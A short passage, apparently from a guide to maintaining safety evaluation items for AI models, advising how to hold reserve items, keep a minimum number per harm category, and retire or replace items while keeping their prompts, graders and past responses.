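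Holding some items in reserve can save money without losing coverage, as skipping tests does in THEO. The tester runs the reserve items before major releases and uses them as fresh items after a failure. If damaged models begin to fail one item in a pair but not the other, both should return to the regular set. Every category should keep a minimum number of active items, perhaps ten, so that retiring items one at a time, each for a good reason, doesn't leave a kind of harm untested.

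When an item needs replacing, the tester should run the old and new versions together for at least one release. The tester should also keep the old item's prompt, grader and full responses after retiring it. If a policy changes back, the tester can then bring the item back with its old record.
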